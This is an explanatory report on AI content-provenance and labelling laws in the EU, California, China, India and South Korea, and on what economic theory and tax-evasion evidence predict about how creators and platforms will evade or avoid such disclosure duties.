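# How regulated parties evade mandatory disclosure, and what it predicts for AI provenance rules

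## What AI provenance rules require, and of whom

AI provenance rules are laws that require companies, and sometimes individuals, to disclose that a picture, video, recording or text came from an AI system. *Provenance information* describes where a piece of content came from and how someone altered it, including whether AI made it. Such rules took effect in China in September 2025, in South Korea in January 2026, in India in February 2026, and in the European Union and California in August 2026. European and Californian lawmakers both say they want to reduce misinformation and fraud.

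AI provenance laws are too new for there to be much evidence of how many of the people and firms they cover will make the required disclosures, or what the rest will do instead. But governments have for decades required other disclosures. People must report their income, companies must publish their accounts and manufacturers must label the contents of their products, and economists have measured how people and firms respond to these rules.

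### One video from maker to viewer

Suppose the owner of a shop that sells frying pans wants an advertisement. The owner types a description into an online video generator and gets back a twenty-second clip of a cheerful woman in a kitchen, praising the pan. Both the woman and the kitchen are synthetic. The owner posts the clip on a social network, where a few thousand people see it. One of them saves a copy, trims it and posts it elsewhere with a joke added.

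The company behind the generator is the *provider*, the party that develops a generative AI system or puts one on the market. It knows that AI made the clip because its own computers produced it, but it cannot tell whether the clip will appear in an advertisement or a private chat. The shop is the *deployer*, the person or organisation that uses an AI system to make content. Its owner knows that AI generated the woman and that customers may think she is real.

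The social network is a *platform*, a service that distributes content that other people upload. Unless an uploaded file carries some trace of its origin, or the owner ticks a box on the upload form, the platform can only run a classifier, a program that guesses from the look and sound of a clip whether AI made it. The viewer usually has even less information, and whoever reposts the trimmed copy may sincerely believe that the woman is real.

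The chain sometimes starts with another party, a *hosting service*, which is a site where others can download generative AI models or their code. If the owner had downloaded a model and run it on a computer in the shop, the model's developer would never have seen the clip.

So the shop owner, who knows the most, is also the one with a reason to keep quiet. If customers trust an AI advertisement less than a filmed one, the owner loses some of their trust by disclosing that AI was used. The *cost of labelling* is the audience, trust or income that a creator loses because content carries an AI label.

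### How marks and labels work

Provenance information can accompany the clip in two forms. A *machine-readable mark*, which California law calls a latent disclosure, is a signal that software can detect in a file or attached to it. A *visible label* is a notice on or beside the content that tells viewers AI was used.

The simplest mark is metadata, which is text stored in the file alongside the picture, like the time and place a phone records with a photograph. Anyone can edit plain metadata, so the better versions add a digital signature. The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A provider that follows the standard writes a short record of which system made the file and when. It then computes a hash, a string of characters that changes if the content does, and signs the record and the hash together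 with a secret key. Other software can check the signature against the provider's public certificate. If someone has changed the record or the picture, the check fails.

A signature does not prevent metadata from being lost, though. Many programs and websites discard it when they resize or compress a file, often for reasons unrelated to AI, leaving an ordinary file with no record of its history.

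An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it sits in the content. The generator slightly alters the pixels, the sound wave or, in text, the choice among similar words, in a pattern too faint for a person to notice. A matching detector then tests for the pattern statistically. Google's SynthID is one such watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies that Google works with on transparency. A watermark is useful only if somebody builds a detector and lets others use it, and a detector for one company's watermark generally will not find another's. Detectors can also miss a watermark or report one that is not there, especially in short texts, which offer few word choices.

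The absence of a mark proves little. The file may be camera footage, it may come from an AI system whose provider never marked it, or the mark may have been lost after the file was made.

Viewers can read a visible label without technical skill or tools, but it works only if a deployer or platform is willing to apply it and the viewer notices it. Someone can also remove a label inside the frame by cropping the picture.

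### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, using techniques that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must also ensure that people who come across the content have some means of detecting the mark. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people in the EU use the output. Source code and standard editing, such as a spelling check or a small colour correction, are exempt.

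Deployers must label a narrower range of content than providers must mark, and people must be able to see or hear the label. It is required on deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic woman with a frying pan therefore counts even if she is not modelled on a real person, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Deployers must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works still need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that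 does not spoil the work. The provider's invisible mark does not fulfil the deployer's duty, because an audience cannot perceive it without a tool.

Article 50 imposes no duties on platforms, because a service that merely passes on other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission only "strongly" encourages such services to preserve the marks and labels that arrive with an upload. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks, including those from deceptive synthetic content. Some platforms label AI content anyway. Meta, for example, announced its approach to labelling in February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

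Private individuals are also exempt. People who make a deepfake in a personal capacity need not label it, even if they spread it on social media. The European Commission gives this example in the guidelines and in a page of questions and answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The exemption ends once the person regularly earns money from the activity. It also doesn't cover the provider, so if a family puts a deepfake on its Christmas card, the company behind the image generator must still mark the picture.

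Downloadable models fall partly outside the law. Article 50 applies to AI systems, including open-source ones, but a model on its own is only a component of a system, so its developer does not have to mark the model's output. That duty falls on whoever builds a system on the model and puts that system on the market.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking. Nobody has to label deepfakes from before August. The guidelines appeared on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

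Firms can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission released in June (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Code adds no duties to those in the Act, as the Commission explains in another set of answers, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), the independent experts who drafted the Code, concluded in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements for most content that can spread online. They therefore ask providers for two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body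 for the news media, considers it the only technology that fits the description of the signed metadata. For deployers, the Code covers the design and placement of labels and supplies an optional EU icon.

As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the Code, 103 of them for the provider section. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or xAI, which both offer widely used image generators. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

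### California

The California AI Transparency Act dates from 2024, and the legislature has amended it twice. In 2025, AB 853 delayed its start to August 2026 and extended it to platforms, hosting services and the makers of cameras and recorders. On 30 September 2026, weeks after the Act took effect, SB 1000 changed providers' duties with immediate effect. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, compares the old and new versions.

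The Act used to cover only providers with more than a million monthly users. It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can access in California, so a firm can no longer avoid the rules by staying below that threshold. The text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a latent disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text, to the extent technically feasible. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The provider must also offer a free tool that anyone can use to check a file, which can be a third party's tool.

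SB 1000 removed the provider's earlier duty to offer users a visible label because, the legislature found, conflicting visible and latent information damages trust in both the content and the people it shows. If a provider knows that a licensee has modified its system so that it no longer complies, the bill gives the provider 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a formal notice, but it does not require the provider to look for such modifications.

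From 1 January 2027 the rules also apply to social networks, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. AB 2713, which became law on the same day as SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026), revised these platforms' duties but kept the starting date. A platform must detect provenance data in the content it distributes, show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-made or as a camera recording, and let them inspect the details. It may not knowingly strip the data out, and AB 2713 extends that ban to files that users download. If a platform chooses to let users download the provenance data, it must use a format that is hard to attach to unrelated content, as a precaution against fakes carrying provenance data taken from other content.

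The platform's duty covers only provenance data that follows, or works with, a widely adopted standard. A platform need not act on a proprietary watermark outside any such standard, or guess the origin of files that carry no mark. If the provider fails to mark the frying-pan clip, the platform has no provenance data to show.

The Act will also cover hosting services from 1 January 2027, TechInformed reports. They may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures in its output. Makers of cameras, phones and recorders must include a latent disclosure option, and embed the disclosure by default, in any device they first produce for sale in California from 1 January 2028, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. This last rule applies to real footage rather than AI output. If real footage carries proof of its origin, viewers have less need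 to catch every fake.

In a statement accompanying the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who drafted the marking half of the European Code say the Californian law helped them negotiate their own rules. A provider can probably meet most of the requirements of both with one marking system.

### China, India and South Korea

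China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, took effect on 1 September 2025 and reach further along the chain from provider to platform than any Western law. Providers must write a mark into the metadata and add a visible label where content could mislead the public. Users may ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a log. Anyone who posts AI content must declare it, including private individuals. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and attach a notice that the content is AI-made if they find a mark, possibly AI-made if the uploader has declared it, or suspected to be AI-made if they detect other traces.

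India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026. Services that let people make synthetic audio or video must label it prominently and embed a permanent identifier where feasible. Large social networks must ask uploaders to declare whether their content is synthetic and use technical means to check their answers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer AI products and services to do the labelling. It imposes no duties on people who merely use those products to make content.

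| Link in the chain | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Mark and means of detection, since 2 August 2026 (older systems: 2 December 2026) | Mark and free checking tool, since August 2026; wider scope since 30 September 2026 | Mark and, for content that could mislead, visible label, since 1 September 2025 |
| Business that posts the content | Visible label on deepfakes and some text, since 2 August 2026 | None | Declaration on posting |
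| Private person who posts it | None | None | Declaration on posting |
| Platform | None under Article 50 | Detect, show and preserve marks, from 1 January 2027 | Check for marks and label accordingly |
| Hosting service | None under Article 50 | No knowing offer of systems that do not mark, from 1 January 2027 | None specific to model downloads |
| Camera maker | None | Mark by default on new devices, from 1 January 2028 | None |

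Responsibility for disclosure in the same advertisement thus falls on different parties in each jurisdiction. In the EU, the visible label depends on the shop owner, who has the most to lose from it. California law requires nothing of the owner, but the provider must mark the clip and the platform must pass the information on. In China, all three have duties, so the viewer may still be informed if one of them fails to comply.

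### Evasion, avoidance and substitute behaviour

People can avoid disclosing something in several ways, which the law treats very differently. *Evasion* means breaking a disclosure duty, either by staying silent or by making a false statement. A plumber who takes cash for a job and leaves it off the tax return is evading, and so is a European shop that posts the pan advertisement without a label.

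*Avoidance* is lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a duty does not apply or reveals little. A saver who moves money into a tax-free account is avoiding tax. Avoidance is also possible under the AI Act. On the Commission's reading, a company is not a deployer if it commissions an advertisement from an agency and takes no part in deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. The duty to label then falls on the agency, and the company can profit from the advertisement without asking how it was made.

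*Substitute behaviour* is anything a regulated party does, lawfully or not, in place of the disclosure the rule was meant to produce. A café that has to tell customers about allergens might print "may contain nuts" beside every item on the menu. It has disclosed something, but customers with allergies are no better informed. A website that put "may contain AI" under every picture would be doing the same. The category overlaps with the other two, since a substitute can be a breach or a lawful workaround. It needs a separate name because a count of missing labels would miss the café.

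Some failures fit none of these headings. For example, a shop owner may not know about Article 50, or an editing program may remove a mark when it saves the file.

### Why taxes, accounts and product labels are the comparison

In each of these fields, one party holds information that others want and that it may be harmed by revealing. Tax offers the best measurements. A waiter's employer reports his wages to the tax office, but the office depends on the waiter to report his tips. The employer's report is an example of *third-party reporting*, which is reporting by someone other than the person concerned. People report wages more honestly than tips, which bears directly on whether a deployer should declare its own AI content or a provider and a platform should do it instead. Many financial disclosure duties begin at a certain company size, so researchers can see what firms do as they approach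 the threshold. Product labels are the closest to AI labels in form. A label may put buyers off, and a manufacturer who dislikes it can sometimes change the product so that the label no longer applies.

The main difference is that anyone can copy and alter a file with almost no effort. A tin of soup keeps its label from the factory to the kitchen because nobody in between has much reason to remove it, and removing a million labels would be hard work. An employee can't withdraw a wage report once the employer has filed it. But each time the frying-pan video is copied, someone may deliberately remove the mark or label, or ordinary software may strip it out. Every provider could obey the law and many viewers would still not learn where the video came from. Compliance rates from tax or food law measure only how often disclosures are made, and the share of AI disclosures that reach viewers may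 be much smaller.

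## What economic theory says about hiding required information

The economic argument that disclosure laws are unnecessary fails for most AI content. According to this argument, sellers of good products will reveal their quality voluntarily, and buyers will assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. The reasons it fails also show who gains by hiding the use of AI. Whether those people would break a labelling law is a separate question, which economists have studied mainly through tax evasion.

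### Why disclosure might need no law

Suppose a market has equal numbers of used bicycles worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 euros. A mechanic inspects every bicycle for free and gives the owner a truthful certificate of its value, which the owner can show to buyers or withhold. Buyers know the range of values but cannot tell what a bicycle is worth by looking at it.

If nobody shows a certificate, buyers will pay the average value, 60 euros. The owners of the 100-euro and 80-euro bicycles can get more than that by showing theirs. Once they do, the remaining bicycles are worth only 40 euros on average, so the owners of the 60-euro bicycles show their certificates too. The average among the rest drops to 30 euros, and the owners of the 40-euro bicycles follow. The owners of the 20-euro bicycles gain nothing by withholding their certificates, because buyers now assume that any bicycle offered without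 one is worth only 20 euros.

Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces the idea back to 1978. Unravelling requires that sellers can prove what they disclose at little cost, and that buyers know the sellers have the information and draw the right conclusion when they don't get it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman with a chart of one furnace's lifetime costs. A buyer who reasons as the theory requires will wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

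Where audiences prefer human work, a filmed advertisement corresponds to the 100-euro bicycle and a synthetic one to the 20-euro bicycle. Unravelling would then start with the people who don't use AI. Photographers would prove that their pictures came from a camera, viewers would conclude that pictures without proof were synthetic, and synthetic pictures would not need labels. The audience's dislike of AI would therefore help unravelling rather than prevent it, because it gives photographers a reason to offer proof.

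AI labelling laws require disclosure from the people it would hurt most, rather than relying on those who would benefit from it to volunteer. Among the new rules, California's duty on camera makers comes closest to the second approach, by helping people prove that their content is authentic.

### Why silence about AI is hard to interpret

Suppose the mechanic charges 15 euros. The owner of a 40-euro bicycle can sell it for 30 euros without a certificate, or for 40 euros with one, which leaves 25 after the fee. So the owner sells it without a certificate, and the unravelling stops. Proving that a photo is authentic also has drawbacks. The photographer needs a camera that signs its files and editing software that preserves the signature, and she may not want strangers to know when and where she took the picture. A newspaper may find this worthwhile, but somebody posting a holiday snapshot gains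 so little from proving it real that even a small drawback would put them off.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye described another obstacle in 1985, which is that buyers may not know whether a silent seller has anything to disclose. Suppose that inspection is free again, but the mechanic has time for only half the bicycles, picked at random. The uninspected bicycles are worth 60 euros on average. Owners of inspected bicycles worth 40 or 20 euros can now withhold their certificates, because buyers can't tell them from owners who have none. They gain by doing so, since a bicycle without a certificate sells for about 51 euros. If the mechanic inspects nine bicycles in ten, only the owners of inspected 20-euro bicycles still withhold their certificates, and the price without a certificate falls to about 34 euros.

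Dye's condition fits AI content best. Most genuine photographs carry no proof of origin, so a viewer cannot tell whether someone is hiding something or has nothing to show. This could change as more cameras sign their files and unsigned pictures look more suspicious, but probably not for many years, because people keep cameras for a long time and many old pictures are in circulation.

Buyers may also fail to think about silence at all. Jin and her co-authors tested this in a laboratory game designed to remove the other obstacles. A sender saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or reveal nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, every sender should reveal the number unless it is the lowest possible. Participants played 45 rounds, switching partners and roles, but many receivers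 still guessed far above the average hidden number.

The senders exploited this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) report that senders' beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average. Receivers guessed better when the experimenters told them the true number after every round. They also guessed better when they could see how often senders with each number had kept quiet, but not when they learned only the average of the disclosed numbers.

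Audiences for AI content rarely get such feedback. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites a blind test by the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos in which 97% of listeners in eight countries could not tell AI music from human music, so someone who wrongly assumes that a human made an unlabelled song will seldom find out. A person scrolling through a feed surely also gives the matter less thought than a paid participant with a single number to guess.

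Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether silence is a breach. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelance work, 39% of workers said they disclose their use of AI only if the client asks, and another 7% said they would not disclose it at all. About a quarter of clients expected workers to bring it up unprompted, but fewer than one worker in ten said they would. A client who expects this will take silence to mean that no AI was used, even when the worker is only waiting to be asked.

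Jin and colleagues list several subtler reasons for silence, some of which also apply to AI provenance. Sellers may avoid learning about their own product so that nobody can ask them to disclose it, as when a company leaves the use of AI to its advertising agency. Sellers of the best products may consider proof beneath them, and a celebrated photographer might leave certificates to lesser-known colleagues. Others keep quiet because disclosure sets a precedent, and a news site that certifies every picture will have to explain the first one it cannot certify.

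The market therefore won't reliably expose AI content, which is a reason for a labelling law. But the law relies on people to label their content when they profit from not doing so, and they profit more when audiences don't suspect that unlabelled content may be AI-generated.

### A model of evasion

The standard model of tax evasion dates from 1972, when Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the economics of crime to tax returns. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, use a simple version in which taxpayers care only about their expected income. It has these ingredients:

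- Y is the taxpayer's true income and y is the income they report, so Y − y is the amount they hide.
- τ is the tax rate.
- θ is the fine, as a fraction of the evaded tax. A θ of 0.5 means that a taxpayer who gets caught pays the tax plus half as much again.
- p(y) is the probability that the tax office detects the hidden income.
- p'(y) is the slope of p(y), the rate at which the probability changes as reported income rises. It is negative, because people who report more, and so hide less, attract less suspicion.

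The taxpayer's expected income is Y − τy − p(y)(1 + θ)τ(Y − y). That is true income, less the tax on what they report, less the chance of detection times the tax and fine on what they hide. The taxpayer picks the y that makes this as large as possible. If the best choice is to hide some income but not all of it, it satisfies

[p(y) − p'(y)(Y − y)](1 + θ) = 1.

The 1 on the right is the gain from evading one more euro of tax. The left side is the expected cost, which has two parts. The taxpayer may have to pay that euro back with the fine, which costs p(y)(1 + θ) on average. Hiding more also makes detection slightly more likely for all the income already hidden, which the p'(y) term captures. The tax rate drops out because the gain and the fine are both proportional to it.

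If the probability of detection were the same however much people hid, the second part would be zero. With a 5% chance of detection, everyone would hide everything unless the fine were at least 19 times the evaded tax. Real fines are far lower and audits are rare, yet most people in rich countries pay most of what they owe. Many economists have taken this as evidence that conscience and social norms keep taxpayers honest. Kleven and colleagues think the model can explain most of this compliance once p(y) has a realistic shape.

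They rewrite the condition as p(y)(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1, where ε is the percentage by which the probability of detection rises when hidden income rises by 1%. Suppose the probability of detection is 10% and the fine is half the tax. Then hiding more income pays as long as ε is below about 5.7. When ε is 5.7, hiding 1% more raises the probability from 10% to nearly 10.6%. So a taxpayer who faces a low risk of detection may still stop well short of hiding everything if that risk rises steeply as they hide more.

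Third-party reporting produces such a climb. Suppose the waiter with the unreported tips earns 30,000 euros in wages and 3,000 euros in tips. If he declares 30,000 euros, his return matches his employer's report, and only an unusually thorough audit would turn up the tips. If he declares 29,000, a computer flags the discrepancy. So he will declare all of his wages and perhaps none of his tips.

This works without an official visiting the restaurant, so the audit rate is a poor guide to the waiter's chances of getting away with it. The size of the fine hardly matters either. If detection is certain, he gains nothing by evading even when the fine is zero, because he has to pay the tax anyway. The model therefore predicts little evasion overall but a lot in the small part of income that only the taxpayer knows about. Kleven and colleagues found roughly this pattern when Danish inspectors audited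 a random sample of returns.

### Deciding whether to label

For a single clip the choice is simpler, since the creator either labels it or doesn't. Suppose a creator would earn 200 euros more by leaving the label off. A creator who cares only about money will leave it off unless the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds 200 euros. That loss includes any fine, lost customers, and platform penalties such as removing the clip or closing the account.

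The loss must exceed 20,000 euros if only 1% of such creators get caught, but only about 333 euros if 60% do. These numbers are illustrative, but this kind of contrast is realistic. An official checking a tiny sample of advertisements might catch 1%. A platform that automatically reads the marks that AI providers put into files could catch far more, and the provider's mark would then work much like the employer's wage report.

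The comparison with wage reporting is imperfect. An employer sends the wage report directly to the tax office, but a mark travels inside the file, and the person it may expose handles that file. A creator may also be able to choose a generator that leaves no mark, while a waiter cannot easily find an employer who files no reports, except by working for cash. Creators therefore have some control over the 60%, and those with the most to gain from hiding will do the most to lower it. A provider that kept its own searchable record of what it had generated would be more like the employer.

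Punishment differs too. A tax office that detects evasion recovers the missing tax, but nobody can undo the views of an unlabelled clip, so the penalty has to provide all of the deterrence. A tax fine also grows with the amount evaded, whereas a flat fine for a missing label might deter an amateur but have little effect on a company whose advertisement reaches millions. After finding an unlabelled clip, an enforcer must still work out who made it and whether the law required that person to label it.

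*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models how creators decide whether to disclose AI use on a platform that shares its revenue with them. Each creator can work without AI, use it and say so, or use it and hide it. AI makes production cheaper, but viewers value labelled AI content at only a fraction f of what it would otherwise be worth to them. This fraction varies among creators, and might be close to 1 for a maker of abstract animations and close to 0 for a war photographer. The platform catches hidden AI use with probability β. When it does, viewers apply a further discount k for the dishonesty, and the platform can add a penalty.

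Without a penalty, creators gain more by hiding AI use than by labelling it whenever f is less than (1 − β)/(1 − kβ). Wu and colleagues use β = 0.6 and k = 0.8 in their illustrations, which puts the threshold at 0.77. Creators who would lose more than about a quarter of their content's value by labelling it therefore do better to hide the AI use, even though the platform catches 60% of concealment. At these values, a penalty of two-thirds of the content's full value would make hiding AI use unprofitable for everyone.

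While AI content is only moderately good, creators with the most to lose from an AI label do best to avoid AI altogether, and concealment is most attractive to those with an intermediate amount to lose. Once AI is so good and cheap that working without it is no longer worthwhile, the creators with the most to lose start using it and hiding it too.

The platform in this model picks the penalty that earns it the most money. It punishes concealment severely while AI content is poor, more mildly as it improves, and finally not at all, because each label or exposure makes valuable content worth less to viewers and so to the platform. By then, more accurate detection also lowers its profit. This suggests that platforms may not police AI labels unprompted, but it rests on the debatable assumption that viewers give unlabelled content its full value however much hidden AI there is. If viewers began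 to distrust everything without a label, the platform would lose money from concealment and have more reason to stop it.

### Why large firms struggle to hide income

Third-party reporting works only if the third party is honest, but an employer and its staff could both gain by understating wages to the tax office and sharing the tax they save. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) explains why this collusion is hard to sustain in a large firm. Their *Economica* article of the same name (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) is based on the same model.

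"Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?" models how firms and their employees could collude to evade tax. If every employee could make a binding promise to keep quiet, the firm would report no wages and nobody would pay tax. But large firms need accurate records to function, and many employees see them. Any of those employees may expose the fraud after a quarrel, out of conscience or by giving an inspector the real records by mistake. If each of N employees independently does so with probability q, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at 1%, that is about 10% in a firm of ten people and 63% in a firm of a hundred.

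Evasion stops paying once this probability reaches 1/(1 + θ). If the fine is half the evaded tax, that happens at 110 employees, even though the tax office in the model discovers evasion only through informants. Rewards lower the number much further. If an informant receives a share δ of the money recovered, no firm with more than 1/δ employees can keep its fraud secret, because at least one employee gains more from reporting it than from taking part. The United States pays informants 15% to 30% in large cases. At 15%, a firm with seven insiders could not keep the secret, although the calculation ignores the harm to informants of losing their jobs and falling out with colleagues.

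In the model, evasion can still survive in small firms that do business in cash and keep no records. A large firm can evade by limiting the secret to a handful of people, as with illegal tax shelters that only a few accountants understand, or by subcontracting cleaning and maintenance to small businesses that underpay their taxes.

A large AI provider resembles the large firm because many engineers would know if it secretly stopped marking its output, and the code would record the change. Outsiders could also expose the breach by running the output through a detector, but they have no such test for payslips. These checks protect only against secret breaches. A provider can openly use a mark that is easy to lose, and its customers have little reason to complain because they may prefer unmarked files.

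The deployer is often a single person. The owner of the frying-pan shop has no colleague who might reveal the use of AI, and if the owner runs a downloaded model, no outside company has records either. Concealment is harder for an advertising agency, since designers, account managers and the client may all have seen how it made a video. The theory predicts that concealment will be concentrated among individuals and very small businesses, and in larger organisations among projects that few people work on.

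### When to make an intermediary answerable

If most of the people who hide AI are too small and too numerous to pursue, the law can turn to the companies whose services they use. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman studied this strategy in an article about accountants, lawyers and others who could stop their clients' wrongdoing by refusing to help. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly benefit from. His answer has four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces:

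1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers would deter it.
2. Intermediaries do not have enough reason of their own to prevent it.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent people, such as honest clients who face more suspicion and paperwork.

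The labelling example shows how the first condition can hold. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, deterring a 200-euro gain requires a 20,000-euro penalty, which few courts would impose on a shopkeeper. An unlabelled frying-pan advertisement may not count as serious misconduct, but a fabricated recording of a candidate on the eve of an election clearly does, and a general labelling law covers both.

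The fourth condition depends on what the intermediary must look for. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know their clients well enough to monitor complicated behaviour. Zittrain points out that a website asked to screen for defamation would have to act as a chaperone, because it would need to judge whether its users' statements were true. A platform that only reads a signed record identifying a file as AI-generated is acting as a bouncer, which takes little effort. If the record is missing, the platform has to guess, and some of the harm from its mistakes falls on people whose real photographs it labels as fake.

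A duty can also discourage intermediaries from checking what they carry. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases from the 1990s. CompuServe, an online service, escaped liability for a newsletter it carried because the court considered it a passive distributor. Another court gave its competitor Prodigy the heavier responsibilities of a publisher because Prodigy screened messages to keep its service suitable for families. That court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996, but a rule that applies only to what a company does "knowingly", as parts of the Californian law do, still gives companies some incentive not to check.

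Kraakman had in mind professionals who stand apart from their clients' misconduct, a description that fits the internet poorly. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, notes that gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A platform that takes a share of the revenue from undisclosed AI videos does benefit. This supports Kraakman's second condition but makes the platform less likely to act reliably, which the third requires. Laidlaw adds that online roles shift. A blogger is subject to the rules of the company that hosts the blog and also decides which readers' comments appear on it.

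The third condition is the hardest to meet for digital content, because software can remove the intermediary. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose file-sharing program people used to copy music and films. According to Zittrain, the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such programs, and newer ones worked without any central service that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to turn next to software developers and ask them to build in ways to recall or change programs after installation. A downloaded generative model presents the same difficulty. Its developer can add marking to the next version, but the old copy will keep producing unmarked pictures for as long as anyone runs it.

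## Random audits and field experiments on reporting

The Danish audits that supported the model of evasion were the first stage of an experiment that Kleven and colleagues ran with the tax agency, SKAT, in 2007 and 2008. SKAT chose the returns at random, so the results describe Danish taxpayers in general. Ordinary audit records would have been a poor guide to how much people evade, because inspectors pick returns that look suspicious.

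### Random audits in Denmark

The sample consisted of 17,764 self-employed people and 25,020 others, mostly employees but also pensioners and the unemployed. SKAT randomly chose about half of them and audited the returns they filed in 2007. It did not audit the other half, even when something in a return would normally have led to an audit. The taxpayers did not know about the audits when they filed, and SKAT did not tell those it audited that they were part of a study. Inspectors checked every item on each audited return, which took up 21% of the agency's audit resources that year.

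The inspectors' corrections came to about 1.8% of net income. Employers, banks, pension funds and other third parties had already reported 95% of all income to SKAT, and taxpayers had hidden about 0.3% of that. They had hidden about 37% of the income only they reported, and this small part of income accounted for 87% of the evasion the inspectors found. These figures come from the 2010 working paper. In the abstract of the 2011 *Econometrica* version, Kleven and colleagues call the evasion rate "close to zero" for income reported by third parties and "substantial" for self-reported income.

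The 37% is a share of net income, after deductions and losses, so it is larger than the share of earnings that people hid. If a carpenter earns 100,000 kroner from private customers, has 60,000 kroner of expenses and hides 10,000 kroner, he has hidden 10% of his earnings but 25% of his net income. In the Danish data, self-reported earnings and deductions almost cancelled out, which made the net figure small and the evasion rate large. Counting only positive items, such as earnings and dividends, taxpayers hid 15.8% of self-reported income and 0.2% of income reported by third parties. The contrast is still very large, but a sixth is a better summary than a third of how much self-reported income taxpayers hide.

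Self-employed people hid 0.9% of the income that a third party reported to SKAT, such as a contractor's fee reported by the firm that paid it, and 11.6% of the rest. They reported the first kind of income almost as honestly as employees reported theirs. This is partial evidence that people whose income nobody else reports are not simply less honest.

The experiment randomised audits but not which income came with a third-party report, so it doesn't quite settle the matter. Contractors who work for firms may differ from those who work for households, and people who want to evade may look for work that leaves no record. Kleven and colleagues acknowledge this problem but find it implausible that it explains the whole gap, which seems right given the gap's size.

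Third-party reporting often goes together with withholding, where an employer deducts the tax before paying the employee. Kleven and colleagues separated the two as far as they could, and found that taxpayers hid 0.2% of third-party-reported income when the payer also withheld tax and 2.1% when it did not. Reporting alone therefore seems to prevent most evasion, though withholding may reduce it further. A platform that reads a provider's mark and applies the visible label itself does something similar to withholding, since the uploader has no further decision to make.

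Kleven and colleagues found that the social and economic traits they could observe together explained about 2% of the variation in who needed a correction, while the presence and size of self-reported income, together with SKAT's automatic warning flags, explained about 17%. Women and church members were slightly less likely to have an error on their return, and married people slightly more likely. People who worked in firms with fewer than ten employees were also more likely to need a correction, which fits the theory that secrets are easier to keep in small firms.

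Some of these corrections must have been for honest mistakes. SKAT rarely imposes fines, because its inspectors find it hard to tell a mistake from fraud. But honest mistakes should sometimes lead taxpayers to overreport, and the inspectors found little overreporting.

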